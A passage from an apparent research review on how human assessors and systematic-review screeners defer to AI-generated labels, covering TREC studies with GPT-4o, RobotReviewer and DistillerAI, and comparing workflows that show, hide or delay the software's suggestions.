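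The task resembles abstract screening, but TREC's passages come from near the top of search results, so relevant ones are more common. Assessors working without AI in 2024 found that about a quarter of the passages contained at least part of an answer, whereas about 5% of the records in Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues' reviews were relevant. Mistakes also matter less at TREC, because each one only slightly changes a search system's score.

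### Does the cited passage support the answer?

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) studied answers that AI systems wrote from retrieved passages. Assessors compared each sentence with the first passage it cited and chose "full support", "partial support" or "no support". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, labelled the same sentence-passage pairs.

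On 22 topics, the assessors judged 6,742 pairs from scratch and gave the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. On 14 other topics, they judged 4,165 pairs with GPT-4o's label in view and matched it 72% of the time. The 56% estimates how often they would have matched GPT-4o without seeing its labels, so the 16-point difference suggests that seeing the labels shifted their judgements toward GPT-4o's.

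The estimate is weaker because the two conditions used different pairs. Thakur and colleagues don't report assigning topics at random, so the 14 post-edited topics may have been easier to agree on. GPT-4o's mix of labels differed slightly between the two sets, but that explains only about 1.4 points of the 16-point gap. Differences between topics could explain more. If agreement typically varied by 10 points from topic to topic, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 7 points between the 14 post-edited topics and the other 22, which would still leave more than half of the gap unexplained.

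The paper reports how many times GPT-4o used each label and the share of all pairs on which the assessor agreed. Dividing one by the other shows how often assessors agreed with each label.

| GPT-4o's label | Assessor agreed, from scratch | Assessor agreed, post-editing | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% | 10 |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% | 25 |
| No support | 76% | 84% | 8 |

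The largest rise by far was for "partial support", the label on which people and GPT-4o disagreed most when they worked separately.

The totals also make it possible to reconstruct roughly which labels assessors chose when they disagreed with GPT-4o. Assessors gave "no support" to 12.8% of the pairs that GPT-4o had labelled "full support", whether they judged from scratch or could see its label. But they gave "partial support" to 21% of these pairs when judging from scratch and only 11% when they could see the label. Seeing the label apparently made assessors less likely to make small corrections but no less likely to reverse a judgement completely. This mostly fits Thakur and colleagues' interpretation that assessors tended to accept GPT-4o's label unless it was obviously wrong.

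These figures allow a rough comparison of how much suggestions to include and suggestions to exclude influenced assessors. Screeners normally keep unclear records, so "partial support" is counted here as keeping a pair and only "no support" as rejecting it. When GPT-4o's label meant "keep", assessors kept 74% of the pairs when judging from scratch and 82% when they could see the label. When it meant "reject", they kept 24% and 16%. Each shift is between 7 and 8 points (0.43 and 0.48 in log-odds), so there is no sign that suggestions to reject had more influence. But differences between topics could hide a real difference in influence of several points, or account for both shifts.

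### What the independent judge could and couldn't see

To find out who was right when GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, Thakur and colleagues asked another person to judge 537 of those pairs.

On pairs judged from scratch, this independent judge agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the assessor in 31%. On post-edited pairs, the figures were 52% and 37%. The assessors had seen and rejected GPT-4o's labels on these pairs, so by the independent judge's labels, about half of their corrections were mistakes. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Deferring more to GPT-4o would have helped with these errors.

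However, any harmful deference would be among the 72% of post-edited pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed. GPT-4o sometimes missed an unsupported claim at the end of a sentence, and if the assessor accepted its label, the pair counted as an agreement. The independent judge saw none of those pairs, so the study can't show how many wrong labels the assessors accepted, or whether post-editing made their judgements better or worse overall.

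### Relevance judgements after the model had removed its rejections

TREC also tested post-editing on a task closer to abstract screening, judging whether a passage is relevant to a query. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) used UMBRELA, a program that prompts GPT-4o to grade passages from 0 (non-relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The study compared fully automatic grading with three ways of involving assessors, each on different topics that the assessors had picked from a list.

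| Condition | Topics | Passages shown to the assessor | Model's grade visible | Share the assessor graded 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 27 | All | No | 52% |
| Filtering | 29 | Only those the model graded 1 to 3 | No | 28% |
| Post-editing | 30 | Only those the model graded 1 to 3 | Yes | 24% |

In the post-editing condition, assessors received the passages in groups and were told, for example, that the model had graded all the passages in a group highly relevant. They never saw the passages that the model had graded 0, which made up 41% of the total. The condition therefore can't show whether a model's suggestion to reject sways assessors.

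Removing passages also prevents assessors from correcting the model's rejections. In the fully manual condition, one assessor gave the top grade to a passage that the model had graded 0. The query asked why cancer rates are higher on the east coast, and the passage was about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with the model in this case, but filtering would also hide a relevant passage that the model had wrongly graded 0.

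The filtering condition is a better comparison for post-editing than the fully manual one, because assessors in both the filtering and post-editing conditions saw only passages that the model had kept. The model's grades were distributed almost identically in the two sets. Assessors rejected 28% of these passages without seeing the grades and 24% when they could see them. Seeing the grades could have made assessors slightly more likely to include passages, or the difference could be due to the topics. Most of the visible grades were 1, which means that a passage seems related but contains no part of an answer, so the suggestion to include was often weak. The share of passages that assessors graded 2 or 3, meaning that they contained an answer, was about the same in both conditions (37% and 36%).

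Totals can stay similar even when assessors favour different passages. Like Sakai and colleagues, Upadhyay and colleagues compared rankings of search systems, one based on the assessors' grades and one based on the model's. Using a standard score for the first 20 results, the average similarity between the two rankings within a topic (1 is identical) was 0.55 for fully manual judging, 0.62 for filtering and 0.72 for post-editing. Seeing the model's grades seems to have brought assessors closer to the model on individual topics. When the researchers averaged each system's scores over all topics before ranking the systems, the similarity was nearly the same in all three conditions, between 0.87 and 0.89.

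Small corrections also became rarer, as in the support study. Assessors gave a 2 to roughly 43% of the passages the model had graded 3 in the fully manual condition, compared with about 30% in the post-editing condition.

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that assistance brought no obvious benefit. The two assisted conditions produced rankings of search systems that were no closer to the fully manual rankings than the model's alone. Errors on individual passages can average out in such rankings, so assistance may still have improved individual judgements, which are what a review team depends on. The researchers also had no topics that two people had judged independently, so they couldn't tell whether people disagreed with the model more than they disagreed with each other.

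*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) disputes the broader claim that automatic grading could replace assessors. According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025), a submission deliberately built to order its search results by a language model's relevance judgements came 5th under automatic grading and 28th under manual grading. The assessors had judged independently. If they had instead edited the automatic grades and moved toward them, the manual grading might have revealed less of this difference.

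Assessors in both TREC studies were stricter than GPT-4o, and models in newer studies are often lenient too. Mackenzie (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that language models consistently gave inflated relevance scores to passages that didn't meet the need behind a query, often with high confidence. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a test on Brazilian Portuguese documents, every model used the "irrelevant" label less often than any human assessor. If a screening tool were equally lenient, deferring to it would mainly produce false inclusions. But the most recent models in Kataoka and colleagues' screening tests tended to miss more relevant records, so leniency in relevance judging may not carry over to screening.

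TREC did not repeat the post-editing test of support labels the next year. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that the 2025 evaluation used assessors and a language model separately.

### Reviewers who corrected RobotReviewer

The remaining study involved people who conduct systematic reviews, but it tested a later stage than abstract screening. After selecting studies, reviewers assess each trial's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its methods distorted the result. RobotReviewer, a free machine-learning program, suggests these ratings and highlights the text that supports them. *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of the program with 41 volunteers, about two thirds of whom had completed at least five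 reviews. The program predates today's language models, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current tools, but the study is still evidence of how reviewers treat suggestions.

Each volunteer assessed four trial reports, randomly selected from a set of 52. Two came with prefilled suggestions, which the volunteer could approve or change, and two came without. The software randomised the order. For every report, the volunteer rated four features of the trial's methods, such as random allocation and blinding, as "low" or "high/unclear" risk.

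The volunteers left 301 of the 328 suggested ratings unchanged, or 92% (the paper gives 91%). They changed the other 27, so at least 14 of the 41 volunteers approved all eight ratings they saw. They changed or replaced the highlighted text much more often, in 38% of cases.

Assessments took an average of 755 seconds with suggestions and 824 without, a reduction of 8%. After adjusting for differences in people's usual speed, the researchers estimated a reduction of 25% (95% CI 8–38). They judged the suggestions only against the volunteers' final answers, so a wrong rating that a volunteer accepted counted in the program's favour. The study therefore can't show whether the suggestions made assessments more accurate.

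The acceptance rate looks high compared with agreement between independent ratings. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* cites average agreement of 65% between people and RobotReviewer, and 79% between two people. If agreement here would also have been 65% without the suggestions, they raised it by about 27 points. The comparison is rough because the trials and the features rated may have differed. But the volunteers also agreed with the program more often than people usually agree with each other, which is hard to explain without some deference.

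Soboczenski and colleagues could have measured this more directly. Each volunteer rated two reports without help, and the researchers could have compared those 328 ratings with the suggestions RobotReviewer would have shown. This would have given an unaided agreement rate for the same people and the same pool of trials. Separating "low" from "high/unclear" suggestions would also have shown whether one kind had more influence.

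The researchers argue that volunteers did not simply approve what they saw, because assisted assessments still took more than 12 minutes on average and people often edited the highlights. This is good evidence that volunteers engaged with the reports, but careful readers can still be influenced by a rating that is already filled in. A volunteer might check the highlights and remove an irrelevant sentence without reconsidering the rating. One volunteer liked the suggested text "so long as it doesn't make people lazy", and another worried that reviewers would read only the highlighted parts.

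The volunteers had also chosen to take part in a study of new software, so they may have been more willing to accept its suggestions than reviewers in general. A later randomised study, *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* (Jardim, Rose and colleagues, 2022), took place during real projects at a public health institute, but it had only six reviewers, too few for a useful comparison of experience levels.

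### Whether expertise protects against deference

None of these three studies gave the same suggestions to professionals and beginners, so none can show whether expertise reduces deference. Soboczenski and colleagues recorded how many reviews each volunteer had completed but didn't report acceptance rates by experience. With only 27 changed ratings, that breakdown would have been very uncertain.

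Non-professionals also defer to machine judgements. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled texts on subjective questions. Those who saw a language model's suggestions adopted them often enough to shift the overall distribution of labels toward the model's. They were no faster than those without suggestions but felt more confident. The tasks differ too much from TREC's to show whether crowdworkers defer more than NIST's assessors.

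*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls uncritical approval of a model's labels the "Rubber-Stamp Effect" and warns that people conform even when a model is demonstrably wrong. But most of the research it cites is about AI advice in other settings, including ethical decisions, rather than professional relevance assessment. In the TREC support study, assessors changed 28% of GPT-4o's labels after seeing them, so their approval was far from automatic. They also remained stricter than GPT-4o, choosing "no support" for 31% of the post-edited pairs, compared with GPT-4o's 19%.

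Training may help people keep to their own standard and reject obvious errors, but help less when a judgement could reasonably go either way. The TREC results fit this explanation, since full reversals stayed as common as before while small corrections became rarer. Without a group of beginners for comparison, the explanation is still a guess. The 2026 screening experiment can't settle it, because its professionals weren't necessarily experienced screeners.

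The type of expertise may matter too. NIST's assessors are practised at judging relevance but may not know the subject, whereas many reviewers know both the subject and the eligibility criteria. That knowledge would help a screener spot an "exclude" label on an obviously eligible trial, but it would help less with the study of exercise and depression, because experience can't supply the details missing from its abstract.

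## Why exclusion suggestions might pull harder than inclusion suggestions

The summary of the 2026 screening experiment doesn't compare the effects of AI disapprovals and AI recommendations, and the TREC assessors who saw GPT-4o's support labels moved about equally in both directions. Suggestions to exclude might still pull harder in abstract screening because relevant records are rarer than irrelevant ones, including a record creates more work, and wrong exclusions usually stay hidden. But screeners also have reasons to resist suggestions to exclude, and experiments could test both sets of reasons.

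### Screeners expect most records to be irrelevant

A screener who has rejected 40 records in a row expects to reject the next one too. An "exclude" label fits that expectation, so the screener may accept it after a quick look, whereas an "include" label is surprising and calls for a second reading. This explanation holds only if people lean toward "no" when relevant records are rare, and check a suggestion less carefully when it agrees with what they expected.

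There is good evidence that rarity makes people lean toward "no" in visual search, where they look for a target such as a tumour in an X-ray. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which 1% to 30% of the images contained a target with one in which 40% to 60% did. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one. The shift was 1.80 standard deviations (95% CI 1.46–2.14), but smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. People's ability to tell targets from other images didn't reliably change. Expertise made no significant difference. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that people reading mammograms missed cancers at 1% prevalence that they found at 50%.

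However, these effects can occur without a suggestion. If rarity has the same effect on people reading abstracts, it lowers p0, the unaided inclusion rate. It strengthens the pull of exclusion suggestions only if an "exclude" label shifts people's decisions more when relevant records are rare.

Researchers could test this by placing the same labelled records in two collections, one with 2% relevant records and one with 30%, and having a control group screen each collection without labels. If the argument is right, "exclude" labels will shift decisions on the shared records more in the 2% collection than in the 30% collection, with shifts measured in Z to allow for the different starting points. The argument is wrong if p0 is lower in the 2% collection but the pull is the same in both.

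### How much weight each label deserves

Some inequality between the two pulls may be justified. Bayes' rule gives the standard for judging this:

odds of relevance after the label = odds before the label × (share of relevant records that get the label ÷ share of irrelevant records that get it)

Suppose a search finds 10,000 records and 200 of them (2%) are relevant. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* examined 24 reviews from a Canadian children's hospital and found that about 3.3% of records were eligible, so 2% is realistic. Suppose also that the tool suggests including 90% of the relevant records and 15% of the irrelevant ones.

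| | "Include" label | "Exclude" label |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant records | 180 | 20 |
| Irrelevant records | 1,470 | 8,330 |
| Chance that a record with this label is relevant | 10.9% | 0.24% |
| Effect on the odds of relevance | Multiplied by 6 | Divided by 8.5 |

The "exclude" labels are right 99.8% of the time and the "include" labels only 10.9% of the time, mostly because relevant records are rare. The 99.8% already reflects that rarity, so a screener who expects a record to be irrelevant and then also treats the label as 99.8% reliable counts the rarity twice. Apart from that rarity, an "exclude" label is only somewhat stronger evidence than an "include" label.

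Which label is stronger evidence depends on the tool's error rates, not on the share of relevant records. For any tool that labels more than half of each kind of record correctly, "exclude" is the stronger evidence if sensitivity is higher than specificity, and "include" is if specificity is higher. In Kataoka and colleagues' depression dataset, Gemini had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 86.3%, so its "include" label multiplied the odds that a record was relevant by 7, and its "exclude" label divided them by 22. With a stricter tool that had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, "include" would multiply the odds by 40 and "exclude" would divide them by only 4.9. Screeners who moved from the first tool to the second should therefore become much more sceptical of suggestions to exclude.

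The screener has also read the abstract and has to combine that evidence with the label. Suppose the screener performs like the average participant in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, with a d′ of 1.92 and a threshold of −0.15. If 2% of records are relevant, this screener includes anything with at least a 1.5% chance of being relevant, and so accepts about 65 needless full-text readings to save one study. If the screener keeps that trade-off, the best response to a label is to move the threshold by the natural logarithm of the factor by which the label multiplies the odds of relevance, divided by d′. For the example tool, this means lowering the threshold by 0.93 after "include" and raising it by 1.11 after "exclude".

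| | No label | "Include" label | "Exclude" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant records the screener includes | 87% | 98% | 50% |
| Irrelevant records the screener includes | 21% | 55% | 3% |

On relevant records, this ideal screener shows an inclusion pull of 11 points and an exclusion pull of 37. Most of the difference comes from the ceiling on inclusion and the rest from the tool's higher sensitivity, not from a bias toward exclusion. The screener misses 10 of the 20 relevant records that the tool labelled "exclude", but across the whole search, missed studies fall from 27 to 14 and false inclusions from about 2,040 to 1,030.

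The calculation assumes that the label adds information beyond what the screener has read. If the same vague abstracts are hard for both the tool and the screener to classify, the label partly repeats what the screener already knows and deserves less weight. After correcting for this overlap, a researcher could say that screeners defer too much to "exclude" labels if their thresholds rise further than the tool's error rates justify. Finding that "exclude" labels shift decisions by more percentage points than "include" labels wouldn't be enough to show this.

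### Excluding a record ends the work on it

Including an abstract leads to a full-text reading and excluding it doesn't, so a tired screener could treat an "exclude" label as permission to choose the quicker option. This would make exclusion suggestions pull harder only if people avoid answers that create extra work, and avoid them more when a suggestion supports the easier answer.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of extra work in an experiment where people checked values from company emissions reports rather than screening abstracts. Each of 2,784 crowdworkers saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a value supposedly extracted by AI, and marked the value correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled the location and type of errors.

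They randomly varied three features of the task:

- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- People who marked a value incorrect either had to type the correct one or could simply move on.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers then scored the other seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

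Participants who had to type a correction marked fewer values incorrect and accepted more of the wrong ones, which supports the idea that people avoid the answer that takes more work. But they also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%, p = 0.028), so needless rejections must have fallen by more than missed errors rose, although there was no difference in accuracy in a model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work apparently discouraged some mistaken rejections as well as some justified ones.

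Higher accuracy in screening wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, because reviewers could avoid many false inclusions but miss a few relevant studies.

Beck and colleagues' experiment also differs from screening because participants had to do extra work when they disagreed with the AI. In screening, including a record creates extra work whatever the software suggests, so overriding an "exclude" label adds work and overriding an "include" label saves it. If people simply avoid work, they will include fewer records with or without suggestions, which lowers p0 and may leave both pulls unchanged. Beck and colleagues had no group without AI suggestions, so their results can't show whether a suggestion makes people more willing to choose the option that takes less work.

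Participants spent about nine minutes on average on the ten tables, and the researchers point out that the burden of correcting might matter more in a longer task. A screener working through thousands of records could be more tempted to save effort than they were.

Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for valid values. A wrong "exclude" label on the running study would be more like the second kind, because to catch it the screener has to know that the abstract of an eligible trial can omit a detail.

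A team could test this argument in screening by randomly assigning some screeners to read the full text of every paper they include and others to pass those papers to a colleague. Half of each group would see AI suggestions. If the effort of reading full texts makes exclusion suggestions more influential, they should influence screeners more in the group that has to read the papers. Requiring a typed reason for every exclusion should reduce that influence.

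### Wrong exclusions bring no feedback

Full-text reading exposes wrong "include" labels but not wrong "exclude" labels, so screeners could come to distrust suggestions to include while still trusting suggestions to exclude. This assumes that they see the results of full-text reading, connect them with the labels and adjust their trust accordingly.

Beck and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that people adjust so readily. Participants whose first three suggestions were all wrong treated the next seven much like participants whose first three were all correct. They may not have noticed the errors, or three examples may have been too few to change their opinion of the AI.

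Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision made people lean further toward "no" when targets were rare, by an extra 0.97 standard deviations (95% CI 0.08–1.86). This is probably because most of the feedback confirms a correct "no", which keeps reminding people how rare the targets are. In some categorization experiments, people who got no feedback became more willing to put borderline items in the rare category. A lack of feedback alone therefore doesn't explain why screeners would become too ready to exclude.

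Screeners, however, get feedback only on the records their team included. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too willing to report cancer. Repeatedly learning of false inclusions could plausibly do the reverse and make screeners too reluctant to include records. But this feedback often arrives long after the decision. In the meta-analysis, feedback summaries at the end of a block of images also had no reliable effect, though all the evidence on them came from one publication.

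If one-sided feedback matters, screeners should defer less to inclusion suggestions as full-text results come in, but defer just as much or more to exclusion suggestions. A team could test this by comparing screeners who receive those results with screeners who don't. It could also tell a third group about relevant records they had wrongly excluded, which should make them defer less to exclusion suggestions if not seeing their mistakes had kept them deferring.

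### Strictness and silence

People may also take a strict judgement as a sign of competence. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review one piece of student work already graded 5 out of 10. A list showed which answers were correct, and the work deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the grade came from a colleague or from AI.

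When the grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the harsh one, and 1.6 points from it if they thought AI had. After adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too generous, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or AI.

This shows that the AI label made harsh grades more influential, not that harsh AI grades had more influence than generous ones. Teachers who saw an AI grade left more error uncorrected when it was too generous (1.8 points) than when it was too harsh (1.6). Nobody graded the work without a suggestion, so some of that difference may reflect teachers' own generosity. The explanation based on competence is also uncertain, because Goulas and colleagues measured teachers' opinions of the grader only after the teachers had given their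 own grades, and teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague whether the grade was too harsh or too generous.

A study could show screeners the same "exclude" and "include" labels, attributed either to software or to a colleague. If the argument is right, attributing the labels to software would make screeners more likely to follow the "exclude" labels but not the "include" labels.

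A tool can also suggest exclusion by leaving an abstract unlabeled. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that when an AI withheld some of its predictions about the causes of patients' respiratory failure, clinicians missed more conditions that needed treatment than they did without AI, possibly because they took a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent. Screeners might likewise read a missing label as "exclude" if their tool flags only the likely inclusions.

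An explicit message seems to influence people more than silence does. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had 152 people without medical expertise search mammograms for simulated cancers, which were present in 10% of the images. Some participants saw a message only when the software suspected cancer. Others saw a message on every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely", and missed more cancers than the first group. The experiment had no group without messages, so it doesn't show whether silence itself caused misses. A screening experiment would need a group with no tool, a group that saw only "include" labels and a group that saw both kinds.

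### Reasons to expect a stronger inclusion pull

Screeners are usually told to include a record when in doubt, so an "exclude" label on a borderline record goes against their instructions. Missing a study is also the mistake they have most reason to fear. Screeners who take both points seriously are likely to accept "include" labels easily and check "exclude" labels with care.

The instruction also raises p0, which leaves less room for "include" labels to affect decisions on relevant records. The labels' effect would therefore be clearer on borderline records that turn out to be irrelevant. A trial could tell half the screeners to include when in doubt and the other half to include only records that clearly meet the criteria. If the instruction protects against suggestions to exclude, the exclusion pull, measured in Z, will be smaller in the first group.

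An "include" suggestion also gives a cautious screener an excuse if the paper turns out to be irrelevant, because the software recommended it too. A screener who overrides the suggestion and excludes a relevant study has nobody else to blame, and the log may show the override.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found some evidence of this pressure. Radiologists looked at the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session, and in the others they saw labels of "normal" or "abnormal" that the researchers had chosen, including 12 wrong ones. When they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, they recommended a scan for 86.0% of the healthy patients wrongly labelled "abnormal", compared with 80.5% when they believed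 it would be deleted (p = 0.03). They also missed more of the cancers wrongly labelled "normal" when they believed the result would stay on file (33.0% against 26.7%), but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The radiologists also read every image without AI, which allows a rough comparison of how strongly the two kinds of AI suggestion pulled. The figures below come from the session in which the result stayed on file and the AI didn't mark the suspicious area.

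| | Follow-up without AI | Follow-up with the wrong label | Pull in points | Pull in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients labelled "abnormal" | 51.4% | 86.0% | 35 | 1.8 |
| Cancers labelled "normal" | 97.3% | 67.0% | 30 | 2.9 |

The suggestion to follow up had the larger effect in percentage points, but the suggestion not to follow up had the larger effect in log-odds. Neither result is secure, because the researchers analysed only five radiologists and only four cancers carried a wrong label, giving 20 readings of those cancers per session. Two misses in the session without AI would have reversed the comparison in log-odds. Half of the X-rays showed cancer, so these radiologists had far less reason to expect a "no" than someone screening abstracts.

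A team could test the excuse argument by telling some screeners that the project lead will see every suggestion they override, and telling others that nobody will. If screeners use "include" suggestions as an excuse, those suggestions should have a stronger pull in the first group, especially on borderline records. If the pull of "exclude" suggestions grows equally, the screeners are probably avoiding disagreement with the software, whatever it suggests.

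## Keeping the human decision independent of the suggestion

A review team can limit deference without waiting for these experiments by choosing when its screeners see a suggestion. They can see it while they decide, only after they have decided, or never. The software makes the same errors in all three cases, but the choice changes how a wrong suggestion can lead to a relevant record being excluded.

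### During the decision, hidden, or afterwards

Suppose the software wrongly suggests excluding the running study of exercise and depression. If the screener sees "exclude" beside the abstract before voting, they may read faster, and nobody has to read anything extra. But the suggestion can lead directly to a false exclusion, and the team never learns how the screener would have voted without it.

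When the software acts as a hidden second screener, a person votes on each record without seeing the software's vote. If the two agree, the decision stands; otherwise a second person, the resolver, decides. If the screener includes the running study, the software can't exclude it alone, because the disagreement sends it to the resolver. The resolver reads only the disputed records, which is much less work than screening everything a second time. The records have to appear in random order, since a ranked list would reveal the software's predictions.

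When the team consults the software after the screener has voted, the vote is already recorded and the software's suggestions don't count as votes. The software flags decisions that look wrong, and someone rechecks them. If the team rechecks only exclusions, the software can't lead it to question the screener's inclusion of the running study. The team has to reread each flagged abstract and read the full text of any record it puts back.

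The table roughly compares the arrangements using the previous section's example, a search that finds 10,000 records, 200 of them relevant, with the same error rates for the tool and the unaided screeners. The screener who sees suggestions is again the ideal one, who gives every label exactly the weight it deserves. In the hidden and later arrangements, a colleague who hasn't seen the tool's suggestion does the second reading. The hours assume 0.9 minutes per abstract and 7 minutes per full text, with one reader for each full text.

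| Arrangement | Relevant records missed | False inclusions | Extra abstract readings | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screener, no software | 27 | 2,040 | 0 | 410 |
| Suggestion visible | 14 | 1,030 | 0 | 290 |
| Hidden second screener | 8 | 910 | 2,940 | 320 |
| Consulted afterwards, exclusions only | 6 | 2,280 | 1,190 | 460 |
| Two screeners, no software, either can include | 4 | 3,650 | 10,000 | 750 |

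Hiding the suggestion from the screener keeps about six more relevant studies than showing it, but takes roughly 30 more hours of work. Consulting the software after the screener has decided keeps another two, but adds well over 100 more hours. Nearly all of that extra time is spent on full texts, because no step removes the studies the screener wrongly included.

These figures assume people and software make errors independently, so they probably overstate how many studies a second reading recovers. When screeners can see the suggestions, the number of missed studies also depends on how they judge the tool. A screener who followed every "exclude" label would miss about 24 studies instead of 14.

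### A poor tool as a hidden second screener

The value of hiding a tool's suggestions is easier to see when the tool is very inaccurate. Gartlehner, Wagner and colleagues (2019) tested DistillerSR's prediction feature in this role in *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*. The software predates today's language models, so its accuracy is only of historical interest, but teams can still use the same workflow.

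Five teams of professional reviewers screened the same 2,472 abstracts on treatments for depression. The reference standard was a published review that had included 42 randomised trials. In each team, two people first screened 300 abstracts to train the software, DistillerAI. One person then screened the other 2,172 without seeing DistillerAI's predictions, which counted as the second vote, and another person settled the disagreements.

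| Team | Relevant studies outside the training set | Missed by DistillerAI alone | Missed by one screener | Missed by screener, DistillerAI and resolver | Disagreements to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 31 | 7 | 7 | 126 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 3 | 3 | 226 |
| 3 | 26 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 100 |
| 4 | 28 | 19 | 5 | 4 | 194 |
| 5 | 31 | 27 | 8 | 8 | 181 |

Across the five teams, DistillerAI missed 86% of the relevant studies on average, while the machine-assisted approach missed 22%, the same as a single screener. In team 1, DistillerAI had a sensitivity of 0.03, while the machine-assisted approach and the single screener both reached 0.78.

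Hiding the predictions from team 1's screener limited the harm from wrong predictions. Otherwise, the screener would have seen a wrong suggestion to exclude on 31 of the 32 relevant records. If those suggestions had made the screener just ten percentage points more likely to exclude each record, the team would have missed about three more studies.

Limiting the harm a bad tool can do doesn't make it a good second screener. A second screener recovers a wrongly excluded record only by voting to include it, and DistillerAI marked only 1% to 3% of records for inclusion. Together, the teams gained one study, and each had to settle an average of 165 disagreements, or 8% of the records. That takes about two and a half hours of reading, compared with about 33 hours for a second person to screen all 2,172 records. A team that replaced the second person with DistillerAI would have saved about 30 hours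 but lost nearly all the protection of double screening.

*Guidance for using artificial intelligence for title and abstract screening* (Hamel, Hersi and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme version of this arrangement for the end of a ranked list. The team sets the software to vote "exclude" on every remaining record while one person screens them. Because the software never votes to include, one human exclusion is enough to lose a study, which Hamel and colleagues list as the risk of this option.

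Hiding predictions keeps the screener's judgment independent of the software, but the software still learns from people's screening decisions, including wrong ones. In the DistillerAI study, pairs of screeners had wrongly excluded five relevant studies in the training sets. These errors had no obvious effect on the predictions. The team whose software performed best, with a sensitivity of 0.32, had wrongly excluded two of the 14 relevant studies in its training set.

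### Whoever settles the disagreements sees the machine's view

When one person and one program disagree, a resolver who knows the person's vote also knows the program's, so deference can return at this point. If the resolver always sided with the program, every final decision would match the program's, because the decisions on which the screener agrees with it already do. Team 2 would then have missed all 27 relevant studies.

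One team missed only three of the 27 relevant trials. DistillerAI had rejected all 27, so the 24 that the screener included went to the resolver, who must have kept them all. Resolvers in the other teams also mostly confirmed the screener's decisions. The paper doesn't report whether resolvers knew which vote was DistillerAI's. If they did, they may have quickly stopped trusting a program that rejected so many obviously relevant trials, and a more accurate one would probably be harder to overrule.

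A team can keep the person who resolves disagreements independent by hiding both votes and presenting the disputed records as ordinary unscreened ones, mixed with some undisputed records. Rayyan, however, reveals its AI Reviewer's decisions when disagreements are being resolved.

Another solution is to drop the resolver and keep every record that either the screener or the software includes. In the 10,000-record example, the team would miss only about three studies, but it would have about 3,200 false inclusions.

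### Finding human errors after the decision

Bannach-Brown, Przybyła and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithms for systematic review*, used a classifier to look for mistakes in screening decisions that people had already made for a review of animal studies of depression. Two people had independently screened 5,749 records in random order, and a third had voted when they disagreed. The researchers divided the records into five parts and trained the classifier on four at a time, so that it scored each record without having learned from the human decision on it. An experienced reviewer then rechecked the records where the score and the human decision differed most, stopping after five correct human decisions in a row.

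The reviewer rechecked 75 records and found 47 human errors: 36 wrong exclusions and 11 wrong inclusions. At 0.9 minutes each, rechecking these records would take just over an hour. An hour spent on most other review tasks would probably recover fewer than 36 records, though some of the 36 may be excluded after full-text reading. In a separate set of 1,251 records, the program flagged ten, including eight wrong exclusions that double screening had missed. Those eight were about 5% of the 163 records in that set that should have passed abstract screening.

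Correcting the errors also improved the program. After the researchers retrained it, it still found 98.7% of the relevant records and correctly rejected 88.3% of the irrelevant ones, up from 86.7%.

The count of human errors depends on the reviewer who rechecked the decisions. Every record near the top of the list was a disagreement with the program, so the reviewer could have worked out which way the program leaned. Any deference to the program would then have been counted as human error. The reviewer upheld the original decision 28 times out of 75, so the reviewer at least did not side with the program automatically. Because the check covered inclusions as well as exclusions, deferring to the program could also have removed relevant records.

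Language models can do the same job without a large training set. *Collaborating with large language models in literature screening for a systematic review* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of GPT models and prompts for a review of college students' skills with generative AI. Two people screened a sample of 162 records. The researchers settled ten mismatches between people and models in group discussion and corrected two human coding errors.

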